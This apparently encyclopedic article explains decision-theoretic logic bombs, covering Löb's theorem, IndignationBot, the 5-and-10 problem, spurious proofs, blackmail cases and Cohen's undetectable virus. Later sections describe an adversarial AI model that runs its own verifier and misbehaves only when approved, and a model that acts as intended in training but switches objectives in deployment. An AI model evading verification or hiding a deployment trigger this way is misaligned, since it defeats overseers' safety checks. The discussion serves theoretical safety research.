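# Decision-theoretic logic bombs: harmful actions triggered by proofs or facts about an agent's own code

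## What a logic bomb is in decision theory

In decision theory, a logic bomb is a decision problem in which a proof or fact about an agent's own code or reasoning triggers a harmful action or outcome. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it wants and knows. In most textbook problems, the payoffs depend on what the agent does, and nobody examines how it decides. In the problems covered here, the agent is a computer program, and the program itself, a rival or the environment can examine its code and work out what it will do. Work on such problems grew from about 2009, in online discussions and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that wanted a theory of good decisions for advanced AI systems.

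A small case comes from *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2*, a blog post about programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses typical payoffs of 2 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. One of the programs, CooperateBot, always cooperates. The other, IndignationBot, can read both players' source code and searches for a proof of the statement "if IndignationBot cooperates, its opponent defects". It defects if it finds a proof and cooperates otherwise.

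IndignationBot finds a proof even against CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever happens. IndignationBot therefore defects, and CooperateBot gets 0 points instead of 2. The proof is valid and contains no mistake about CooperateBot. It relies on the fact that IndignationBot will defect, and IndignationBot will defect because it will find the proof. The same thing happens against every opponent, so two copies of IndignationBot get 1 point each instead of 2. Most of this section covers the logic needed to explain how such a circular proof can be valid.

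A logic bomb in this sense has a trigger, which is a condition on the agent's code or reasoning, a checker that tests that condition, and a payload, which is the harm that follows when the condition holds. IndignationBot's trigger is the existence of a proof that its cooperation would be met with defection. Its checker is its own proof search, and its payload is its own defection. Separating the parts helps when disarming a logic bomb, because a designer who wrote the checker can rewrite it, while a designer whose program faces someone else's checker can only change what that checker will find.

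"Logic bomb" has no settled definition in decision theory, and the one given above is a working definition. Computer security has long used the phrase for code that, as *Logic Bombs* puts it, lies dormant until some event triggers it, and TV Tropes collects stories in which a hero breaks a machine by feeding it a paradox. Decision theorists discuss their cases under individual names. The closest thing to a common published name appears to be "Löbian pitfalls", a heading in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020). That paper considers an agent that reasons in a logical system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic and encounters a proof, within that system, that it will take some action. If the agent goes along with the proof, it is vulnerable to spurious proofs, which show that an action has bad results but are valid only because the agent will not take that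 action. If it is willing to defy the proof, it is vulnerable to a problem called Troll Bridge. The heading is narrower than the working definition because it leaves out cases where nobody proves anything to the agent and another party reads its code and acts on what it finds.

### Where the trigger sits

The trigger can sit in the agent's own decision rule, in another program that reads the agent's code, or in the environment.

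IndignationBot's own rule contains the trigger. So does the rule of the agent in the 5-and-10 problem, which can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would bring it nothing. These failures can happen without an adversary. The designer wrote a rule of the form "if you prove this, do that", which looked sensible but leads to a bad action when applied to the program that contains it.

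When another program checks the agent's code for the trigger, the setting is usually an open-source game, in which programs can read each other's source code before they move. One player may have a rule to defect as soon as it proves something about the other. A person can also read the code. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI agent that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who has obtained its source code and can use it to predict exactly what the agent will do. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is very averse to risk and deploys the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. The trigger is therefore a fact about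 the agent's code, that it pays when threatened, which the researcher checks by predicting the agent's response. The researcher doesn't deploy the virus against an agent whose code would make it refuse.

In the remaining cases, the condition is part of how the environment assigns payoffs. In Troll Bridge, for example, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it on the basis of an inconsistent logic. These papers usually write the whole environment as a program, so there is no formal difference between the troll and another agent, but in practice their incentives differ. A blackmailer wants money and has no reason to threaten an agent that will not pay, so changing the agent's code changes what the blackmailer does. The troll gains nothing either way, so it follows the same rule whatever the agent's policy is.

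### How a program can refer to its own code

All of this assumes that a program can contain a description of itself. It can, using a trick that Douglas Hofstadter named quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program doesn't have to store a full copy of its own text, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The trick also works in English, as in this instruction: *Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction, although the quoted part is only half of it.

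A self-referring program does the same. It stores a template of itself with a gap, and when it runs, it fills the gap with a quotation of the template. This gives it its own full source code as data, which it can analyse like any other text. Soares and Fallenstein trace the general result to a fixed-point theorem of the logician Hartley Rogers, which guarantees that for any computation on a program's text, some program performs that computation on its own text. Two programs can refer to each other by the same means. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, uses quining to set up an agent and a universe that each have the other's source code.

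### Provability inside arithmetic

The agents in this literature look for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. They don't mention programs or proofs, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to encode proofs as numbers. Every formula and every finite list of formulas can be assigned a number, which makes checking whether a list is a correct proof a mechanical calculation. Some formula of arithmetic is therefore true of two numbers exactly when the first codes a correct PA proof of the formula coded by the second. A run of a program is also a finite sequence of steps, so the same coding turns "this program returns 1" into a sentence of arithmetic.

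Logicians write □P for the claim that some number codes a PA proof of P. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, carefully distinguishes □P from PA ⊢ P, which is easy to confuse with it. PA ⊢ P is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that there is a finite PA proof of P. □P is a sentence of arithmetic, so it can be a premise or conclusion in a PA proof. When an agent searches for a proof of some P about itself, whether the search succeeds depends on whether PA ⊢ P. The agent uses □P to reason about what would happen if the search succeeded.

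The arrow can also cause trouble, because "if A, then B", written A → B, means less in logic than in conversation. This material conditional is false only when A is true and B is false, so a false A makes it true whatever B is. "If 2 + 2 = 5, then Paris is in Peru" is a true material conditional. Likewise, once PA proves that A is false, it also proves A → B for every B, because anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion).

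This is a problem for an agent that weighs its options. Suppose a program will return action 1. Then the conditional "if the program returns 2, it earns a thousand dollars" is true, and so is "if the program returns 2, it loses ten dollars". The truth of such conditionals therefore doesn't show how good action 2 is. The program's choice depends on which of them it can prove and what it does with the first ones it finds.

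Gödel also showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Write ⊥ for some fixed absurdity, such as the denial of 0 = 0. PA is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and the arithmetic sentence ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of ⊥") expresses this. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts that Gödel stated this result, his second incompleteness theorem, at the end of his 1931 paper for every consistent theory of this kind that contains enough arithmetic and has axioms a machine could list. The chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* sketches the argument, which starts from a sentence G that is equivalent to its own unprovability. By the first incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA does not prove G. PA can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if PA is consistent, then G is unprovable". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove that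 G is unprovable. It would therefore prove G, which the first theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

An agent that acts on proofs in PA therefore cannot prove in PA that its search will never find a proof of something false. The troll under the bridge acts if the search finds such a proof.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence G amounts to "this sentence is not provable". In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether the opposite sentence, "this sentence is provable", is itself provable. Call it H, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. Either answer seems consistent. If PA proves H, then H is provable and therefore true. If PA does not prove H, then H is false, and no contradiction arises.

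Martin Löb settled it three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* relates. H is provable, and therefore true. His theorem is more general:

> If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem says that if PA proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" for a particular sentence P, then PA proves P. So PA proves this conditional only for sentences it also proves, even though the conditional is true for every sentence, because everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers. The theorem also answers Henkin's question of whether PA proves H, a sentence that is provably equivalent to □H. The equivalence gives PA ⊢ □H → H, so PA ⊢ H by Löb's theorem.

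The proof is short. It needs three facts about provability, now called the Löb conditions:

- If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable.
- PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
- PA ⊢ □A → □□A. The first fact holds inside PA as well.

It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which is quining for sentences. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Assume that PA ⊢ □P → P, and use the lemma to obtain a sentence B that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P".

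1. PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → P), by the choice of B.
2. PA ⊢ □B → □(□B → P), from step 1 and the first two conditions.
3. PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □P), from step 2 and the second condition again.
4. PA ⊢ □B → □□B, which is the third condition.
5. PA ⊢ □B → □P, from steps 3 and 4.
6. PA ⊢ □B → P, from step 5 and the assumption that □P → P.
7. PA ⊢ B, because step 6 is the right-hand side of step 1.
8. PA ⊢ □B, from step 7 and the first condition.
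9. PA ⊢ P, from steps 6 and 8.

The assumption is used only at step 6. Before that, PA has shown that a proof of B would yield a *proof* of P. With the assumption, a proof of B would yield P itself, and the remaining steps follow from the definition of B.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is an absurdity. Readers used the example "2 + 2 = 5" in an online discussion of a MIRI report on Löb's theorem, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. Since 2 + 2 = 5 is false, "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, then 2 + 2 would equal 5". If PA proved the first statement, it would also prove the second, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

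*Löb's Theorem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains that anyone who wants to prove P may start by assuming that P is provable and then try to derive P. This rarely helps with ordinary mathematical statements, because PA usually cannot get from "there is a proof of P" to "P". It is much more useful for statements about programs that act on proofs. If a program's code contains the instruction "on finding a proof of P, do what makes P true", then PA can prove □P → P from the code. That is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so P follows whether or not anyone intended it. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire, who wrote the report that those readers discussed, says that this theorem from 1955 turns up in so many papers on AI because it captures the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

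IndignationBot is such a program. Let P be "IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot", and suppose PA proves P. Then PA also proves "if IndignationBot cooperates, CooperateBot defects", because it has refuted the if-part. IndignationBot searches for a proof of that conditional, so it finds one and defects, which makes P true. This argument can be formalised in PA, so PA ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P, and IndignationBot defects. Before applying the theorem, it seemed just as coherent that no proof exists and IndignationBot cooperates, much as it seemed that Henkin's sentence might be false. The argument uses no facts about CooperateBot, so the result holds for any opponent. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2* concludes that the program behaves exactly like one that always defects.

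The argument puts no limit on the length of the proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point and return an answer. Levine reports that Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at proofs of length k, and that the Löbian behaviour still appears once k is large enough. How large k must be is an open problem. A good bound would turn the argument, in Levine's words, "from a possibility theorem into a budget". The basic reasoning is not in doubt, because by 2026 Duclaux and colleagues had formalised the theory of proof-searching game players in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

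### The proof-based agent

Most of the cases that follow concern an agent with a more natural design than IndignationBot's. This kind of agent searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions and takes the action with the best proved result. Suppose that world() is a program that calls agent() and returns the agent's payoff, or utility. The agent has the source code of both programs.

```
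def agent():
    for every PA proof up to length N of "agent() = a → world() = u":
        record u as a proved utility of action a
    if there is no record: return a default action
    return the action with the highest proved utility
```

The post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* applies an early version of this design to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to also take a second box, which always holds a thousand dollars. When the predictor works by running the agent's code, world() calls agent() twice, once to fill the boxes and once to see what the agent takes. It is then easy to prove that taking only the closed box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box.

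False premises don't mislead the agent, even though it will return only one action, so every conditional about another action has a false premise and is therefore true whatever it promises. According to the post, if the agent proved that some action would yield a huge sum, it would take that action and make the premise true. The sum would then have to be real, or else PA would have proved a falsehood.

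Nothing comparable protects the agent against false warnings. If it proves that an action yields little, it does not take the action, so the conditional is true because its premise is false. A commenter on the post immediately noticed part of this problem, using the example of an agent that relies on estimated probabilities for such conditionals instead of proofs. In the example, action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but a malicious estimator assigns 99% probability to "action 1 yields 1" and to "action 2 yields 5". The agent picks action 2 and collects 5. Both conditionals are true, the one about action 1 because the agent never took it. The commenter thought that the proof-searching agent was safe from this problem, but the 5-and-10 problem later showed that it is not.

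Soares and Fallenstein use a slightly different agent, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first course of action that PA proves leads to the outcome being considered. They run it on a variant of the blackmail case in which the researcher holds the agent's original source code. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if there is no blackmail, −100 if the agent pays and −150 if it refuses and the virus goes off. Starting with 0, the agent finds no proof that paying leads to that outcome, since an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher's copy of the code also refuses. It returns "refuse", and the virus is never used. The same way of reasoning that sets off one logic bomb therefore disarms another. However, the procedure needs an oracle that can settle whether a proof exists, so Soares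 and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of good choice rather than a program to run.

Soares and Fallenstein also show that the procedure easily breaks down when applied to a program other than itself. Suppose a program always returns Low, where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, and the procedure is used to find the best choice for that program. PA proves that the program does not return Medium. By explosion, it also proves "if the program returns Medium, the outcome is 3", so the procedure may well report Medium as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether the question makes sense for such a program, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent.

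### Four decision theories and the action not taken

The proof-based agent is one attempt to make a particular decision theory precise. Four decision theories come up regularly in arguments about logic bombs.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best results. Its standard formal version takes a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links that lead into the agent's action, sets the action by hand and computes what follows. Updateless decision theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which the reader imagines being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code. The theory picks the best overall policy, a plan for every possible observation, without first conditioning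 on what the agent has observed, and it counts the effects of that policy wherever the same algorithm runs. Functional decision theory treats the decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best consequences. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes it as similar in structure to causal decision theory, but corrected to account for logical connections between an agent and its surroundings.

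Decision theories give different answers in the blackmail cases. Once the virus is in place, causal decision theory recommends paying, since losing 100 million is better than losing 150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so the researcher deploys the virus. An updateless agent compares the policies "always pay" and "never pay", sees that only payers receive the threat, and refuses to pay.

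A different scheme, also from Soares and Fallenstein, exploits evidential decision theory. There is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will cost the agent 150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict the agent, requests 100 million if, and only if, either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The request explains these conditions. Once the agent has received it, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying, although payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent that always refuses loses 0.6 million on average, while one that always pays loses just over 100 million, because it gets the request 99.6% of the time. Causal decision theory correctly recommends refusing. Here too the trigger is a fact about the agent's code, but whether that fact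 holds depends on which theory the code implements.

All four theories require evaluating actions the agent will not take, which is hard for an agent that knows its own code. A deterministic program that has worked out what it will do assigns probability zero to every other action. Evidential decision theory then divides by zero, so the value of the alternatives is undefined. Causal decision theory sets the action by hand, which requires a model in which the action is a single item separate from the machinery that produces it, but a sufficiently accurate description of a computer contains only transistors. The updateless and functional theories need a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a program returned an output that it does not return. If the program returns 5, assuming that it returns 10 contradicts arithmetic, so one must decide which other facts of arithmetic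 to give up and which to keep. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory answer to this question and that it was not clear whether one existed. Demski and Garrabrant still listed it among the major open problems of decision theory in 2019.

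## How this differs from a logic bomb in computer security

In computer security, a logic bomb is code that someone hides in a program and that does damage when a certain condition holds. The official US definition, in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that the code be malicious and inserted on purpose. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, adds that it is inserted secretly.

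A recent court case involved Davis Lu, a software developer who worked for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019. Prosecutors did not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identified it as the power management firm Eaton. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* dates the start of the sabotage to a 2018 reorganisation that reduced Lu's responsibilities and system access. By 4 August 2019 he had planted code that kept creating new threads until servers crashed or hung. He had also written code that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account in Active Directory, its directory of users. He named this code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

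The code went off on 9 September 2019, affecting thousands of users around the world and costing the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to the Department of Justice, the company had placed Lu on leave that day and asked for his laptop. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, in *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, says instead that the company dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Both say his employment ended in October 2019, which fits leave better than dismissal. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. On 21 August 2025, Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with restitution to be decided later. Prosecutors called the code a "kill switch", but it fits NIST's definition of a logic bomb.

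### Comparing the two senses

Lu's code had the same three parts as the cases in decision theory. The trigger was his disabled account, the checker was the code that looked up the account, and the payload was the lockout. But Lu meant to do harm, as the security definition requires, while the cases in decision theory may involve no saboteur. IndignationBot's designer, for example, need not have meant any harm by its rule.

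The blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein contains both kinds of logic bomb. The researcher's virus is a logic bomb in the security sense, triggered by a missed payment deadline. The decision-theoretic one is triggered by the fact that the agent's code gives in to threats. The agent's own designer made it that way, without intending harm.

Concealment matters much less in decision theory. Lu's search history showed that he had looked up ways to hide processes, and a colleague who had found and understood his code could have disarmed it. IndignationBot does not need concealment. Its harmful proof even requires the source code to be available, because the proof derives the program's defection from that code in PA, and a program without access to the code could not carry out the argument.

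The triggers also differ in whether they can change over time. Lu's code checked the status of an account, which could change on any day, and would have stayed dormant while the account remained active. Whether PA proves that IndignationBot defects is a fact of arithmetic that depends on the program's text, and later events cannot change it.

An administrator can usually remove a security logic bomb by deleting the lines that contain it. One exception, described by Fred Cohen (1984) in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, is a C compiler designed by Ken Thompson. It recognises when it is compiling a system's login program and adds a secret way in for its author. It also recognises and infects new versions of itself, so even a clean copy of the compiler's source code produces an infected compiler. In IndignationBot, by contrast, the lines that cause the harm are its decision rule. Without them it always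 cooperates, so any program that always defects can exploit it. When the checker belongs to another program or to the environment, the agent's designer has no lines to delete.

Lu's code harmed his employer and its users. A decision-theoretic logic bomb often harms the agent itself, as when IndignationBot plays against a copy of itself, though when it plays against CooperateBot, only CooperateBot is harmed.

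In science fiction, a paradox can disable a computer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Paradox* entry gives Gordon R. Dickson's 1951 story "The Monkey Wrench" as an example, and TV Tropes describes the *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd", in which Captain Kirk and Harry Mudd use the liar's paradox on an android. The agents in decision theory are not disabled this way, because their proofs are valid and the agents act on them as designed.

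### A virus that consults its own detector

A program that Cohen devised in the 1980s fits both senses of the term. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) defines a virus by how it spreads: it alters other programs to include a possibly modified copy of itself. His simplest example is a virus that carries an ordinary logic bomb. It infects a file and then does damage if a trigger condition holds. In one version, it enters an endless loop if the year is later than 1984.

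Cohen then put a further condition around the whole thing. Let D be a virus detector, a program that reads the text of any program, always finishes, and answers either "virus" or "not a virus". The contradictory virus, CV, runs D on its own text:

```
program CV:
    if D(CV) = "not a virus":
        infect another program
        if the trigger condition holds: do damage
    run the host program as usual
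```

CV can include D's code as a subroutine and obtain its own text by quining. We assume that the host program is harmless and running D infects nothing.

1. D always finishes, so when CV runs, D returns one of its two answers about CV.
2. Suppose the answer is "virus". CV then skips the infection and only runs the host program. It never infects anything, so it is not a virus, and D has raised a false alarm.
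3. Suppose the answer is "not a virus". CV then infects another program, so it is a virus, and D has missed it.
4. D is therefore wrong about CV whichever answer it gives. Nothing in the argument depends on how D works, so every detector of this kind is wrong about some program.

Which program defeats a detector depends on the detector. A second detector could classify CV correctly by running D on it and reporting the opposite of D's answer, but someone could then write a new contradictory virus around the second detector. Cohen reaches the same conclusion in general, that any particular virus is detectable but every detector has some virus that can get past it.

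CV is a logic bomb in both senses. Someone plants it to harm others, and an ordinary trigger, such as a date, controls the damage. But the outer trigger is a fact about CV's own code, namely that the checker D clears it. D would still be wrong if CV's author published every line. IndignationBot defects when it finds a proof that it will defect, which makes the proof's conclusion true. CV does the reverse, responding to D's verdict on its behaviour by making that verdict false. Gödel's sentence, which amounts to a denial of its own provability, differs in much the same way from Henkin's, which amounts to an assertion of it.

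Cohen used the same trick against detectors that compare a suspicious program with a known virus. Two variants of a virus each run the detector to check whether they are equivalent. If it reports that they are, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it reports that they are not, neither prints anything and they behave identically.

### Rice's theorem

Cohen's result is an instance of a theorem from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour when it runs has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Infecting other programs is such a property if the files a program changes count as part of its output. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, which a computer can check by counting.

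One proof of the theorem generalises Cohen's construction. It starts with one program that has the property and another that lacks it. Given a supposed decision procedure for the property, we can write a third program that runs the procedure on its own text. If the procedure returns "yes", the third program behaves like the one that lacks the property, and if it returns "no", like the one that has it. The procedure is therefore wrong about the third program.

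Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply this to AI systems. They suppose there is a judge, a program that marks each output of an AI model as acceptable or not, and ask whether a verifier could tell if an arbitrary model's outputs will always pass. An adversarial model can run the verifier on its own code, then produce an unacceptable output for some input if the verifier approves the model, and only acceptable outputs if the verifier rejects it.

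Keeping a virus detector's code secret may make its mistakes harder to find, but it can't make the detector perfect. Attackers who never saw the code could not write a program that consults the detector, but *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* by Evans gives an argument that doesn't rely on such a program. Evans takes any program P and redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of files, so that P itself cannot infect anything, then adds an infection routine that starts when P finishes. The combined program is a virus exactly when P finishes, so a perfect detector would reveal whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve.

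### What detectors can still do

A detector can still be right about a great many programs, and it can return "unknown" for others. Suppose D has this option and CV still infects only when D clears it. If D returns "unknown" for CV, CV does nothing harmful, and D's result is not false. If CV's author changes the rule so that it infects unless D labels it a virus, "unknown" leads to an infection, but D has still not cleared the program. A user who runs only cleared programs stays safe in both cases, but has to do without some harmless programs.

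Tools that check software already work this way. The *Call for Participation* for SV-COMP, an annual competition for program verifiers, allows three answers: the program meets its specification, the program violates it, or "unknown", which also covers crashes and timeouts. Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation* gives the 2024 scoring. A tool earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program meets its specification and 1 for correctly finding a violation. It loses 32 points for passing a faulty program and 16 for a false alarm, and "unknown" scores 0. Under these rules, a definite answer has a positive expected score only if it is more than about 94% likely to be right.

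Another way around Rice's theorem is to write programs so that a machine can check them. The theorem covers arbitrary programs, but a checker can reject any program that isn't in a restricted form. Compilers for many languages do this when they reject programs whose data types they cannot verify. Melo and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. They start from a finite set of models and operations that provably have the desired property, and build further systems only by combining these in ways that preserve it. They also describe a filter for any model that always finishes its computation. A judge, which is the hard part to write, examines each output before release, and the system replaces any output that fails with a default one that passes. CV's trick does not work against this filter, because the filter inspects the model's outputs rather than predicting them.

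Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting attention to finite, halting systems does not solve the problem. He accepts that one can in principle check a single fixed system, although this may take too much computation to be practical. Even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, an example from Evans, has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. But an AI system that rewrites itself might become one that nobody has checked, and Gumbau Mezquita uses a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations. This is a strong objection to checking arbitrary systems, but a weaker one to building a system from proven parts, provided the system changes itself only by steps that preserve the proven property. Whether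 an agent can prove enough about its successors to guarantee this is a separate problem, and Löb's theorem is one obstacle.

A trained model is harder to inspect than Lu's code because its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted in training, and a trigger need not correspond to any line that a reader could find and delete. Somebody may have planted the trigger through the training data, or it may have arisen unintentionally. Melo and colleagues consider it theoretically possible for a large enough model to carry out the intended function during training and switch to another objective in deployment. Tests reveal such a switch only if they include an input that triggers it. Gumbau Mezquita lists finite test coverage among the practical limits of verification, since by his definition a single violation on an untested input makes a model unsafe. A model that reads just 1,000 bits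 has more than 10^300 possible inputs. An output filter could work without finding the trigger, but only with a judge that recognises the harmful output.

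## Proofs that make a bad choice come true, and the rules that block them

Unlike virus detectors and output filters, which examine a program from outside, a proof-based agent examines its own code. The spurious proofs it finds about itself can act as an unintended logic bomb.

### An agent that obeys proofs about its own action

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes the simplest agent with this weakness, which takes an action whenever it encounters a proof that it will take that action. The policy looks harmless because PA proves only truths, so an agent that has proved what it will do might as well do it.

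Let A be the action the agent returns, and let action 1 be something bad for it, such as giving away all its money. Suppose the agent searches for a PA proof of "A = 1" and returns 1 if it finds one.

1. If PA proves A = 1, the search finds the proof and the agent returns 1.
2. Step 1 relies only on the agent's code, so PA can formalise it: PA ⊢ □(A = 1) → A = 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A = 1.
4. The search therefore does find a proof, and the agent gives away its money.

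The argument would work for any other action in place of action 1, but this doesn't make PA contradict itself when the agent has several options. Suppose the agent looks for a proof of A = 1 and, only if there is none, for a proof of A = 2. PA cannot show that a proof of A = 2 would lead to action 2, because the agent may already have found a proof of A = 1 and acted on it. Löb's theorem therefore gives only a proof of A = 1. Whoever sets the search order, or shows the agent its first proof, therefore controls what it does.

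### The 5-and-10 problem

Few designers would tell an agent to obey proofs about itself, but a more sensible instruction has the same effect in the 5-and-10 problem. In this problem, an agent that cares only about money must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill.

The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. Since it knows that it always picks the larger sum, it infers that $5 must be more than $10 and that it should take the $5. The agent has treated its own competence as evidence about the option. The post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* has a similar example, in which a professor imagines slashing his own car's tyres. Since he is sensible, he must have had an excellent reason if he did it, perhaps a desperate need for an excuse to miss an appointment, but that doesn't give him a reason to slash them now.

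Demski and Garrabrant give a formal version. The world program U returns 10 if the agent takes the ten and 5 if it takes the five. The agent has the source code of both programs:

```
def A():
    search for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)",
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof with x > y turns up: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

One would expect the search to find no proof with x > y, so the agent would take the ten. But let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

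1. If PA proves P, a long enough search finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because its premise, A() = 10, is false.
3. PA can formalise steps 1 and 2, so PA ⊢ □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ P.
4. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the five.

This is a spurious proof in the sense given earlier. Further thought won't correct the agent, because "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true as a material conditional when the agent never takes the ten. Experience won't correct it either, because the agent never sees what taking the ten would get it.

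Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having their agent treat the bills differently. It takes the five if it finds a suitable proof and the ten by default. They also consider a more even-handed agent that searches for any proof about what its actions yield, shortest first, and takes the better action. This agent takes the ten, because PA has very short proofs that each bill is worth its face value.

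### A malicious proof searcher

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer and MIRI research associate, built an example in which the agent itself looks blameless. The agent receives a proof from another program instead of searching for one, and acts on it only after checking that it is valid. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the threat that such proofs pose to updateless decision theory (UDT).

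In Slepnev's first attempt, the agent A takes a proof P as input, and P must show that some action is best when A receives P. This cannot work, because P would have to mention A(P) and so contain a full copy of itself. Slepnev therefore adds a program Q that produces the proof. The proof can then refer to A(Q()), which is short no matter how long Q's output is.

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1, otherwise 10

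def A(P):
    if P is valid and proves, for some a and u, that
        "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise: choose an action in some other way
```

A's code requires the proof to establish both what action a yields and that no other action yields more. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10, so an honest searcher would supply a proof that action 2 yields 10 and that this is the maximum.

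Let X be the statement "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". Slepnev's Q goes through all possible proofs one by one and returns the first proof of X that it finds. X and Q refer to each other, which quining makes possible.

1. Suppose PA proves X. Q goes through every proof, so it eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
2. A checks this proof, finds it valid, and returns the action it recommends, which is 1.
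3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half starts from the false premise A(Q()) ≠ 1, so it is true as well.
4. Steps 1 to 3 follow from the code of the three programs, and PA can formalise them. Hence PA ⊢ □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ X.
6. Q really does find a proof of X, A really does return 1, and U pays 5 instead of 10.

A's check cannot prevent this, because the proof contains no mistake. Before A acts, X looks false to anyone who reads U, since U returns 10 for any action other than 1. X becomes a theorem because A accepts proofs of X and Q accepts only proofs of X. Slepnev concludes that an agent needs more than a reliable source of mathematical arguments, since valid arguments can lead it to any action.

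### How it can happen by accident

Slepnev argues that a designer could end up with something like Q by accident. Suppose U runs a long and complicated computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best then has to cover the whole computation. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about as short as before, because it shows that A returns 1 and doesn't need to cover the branch that contains the computation.

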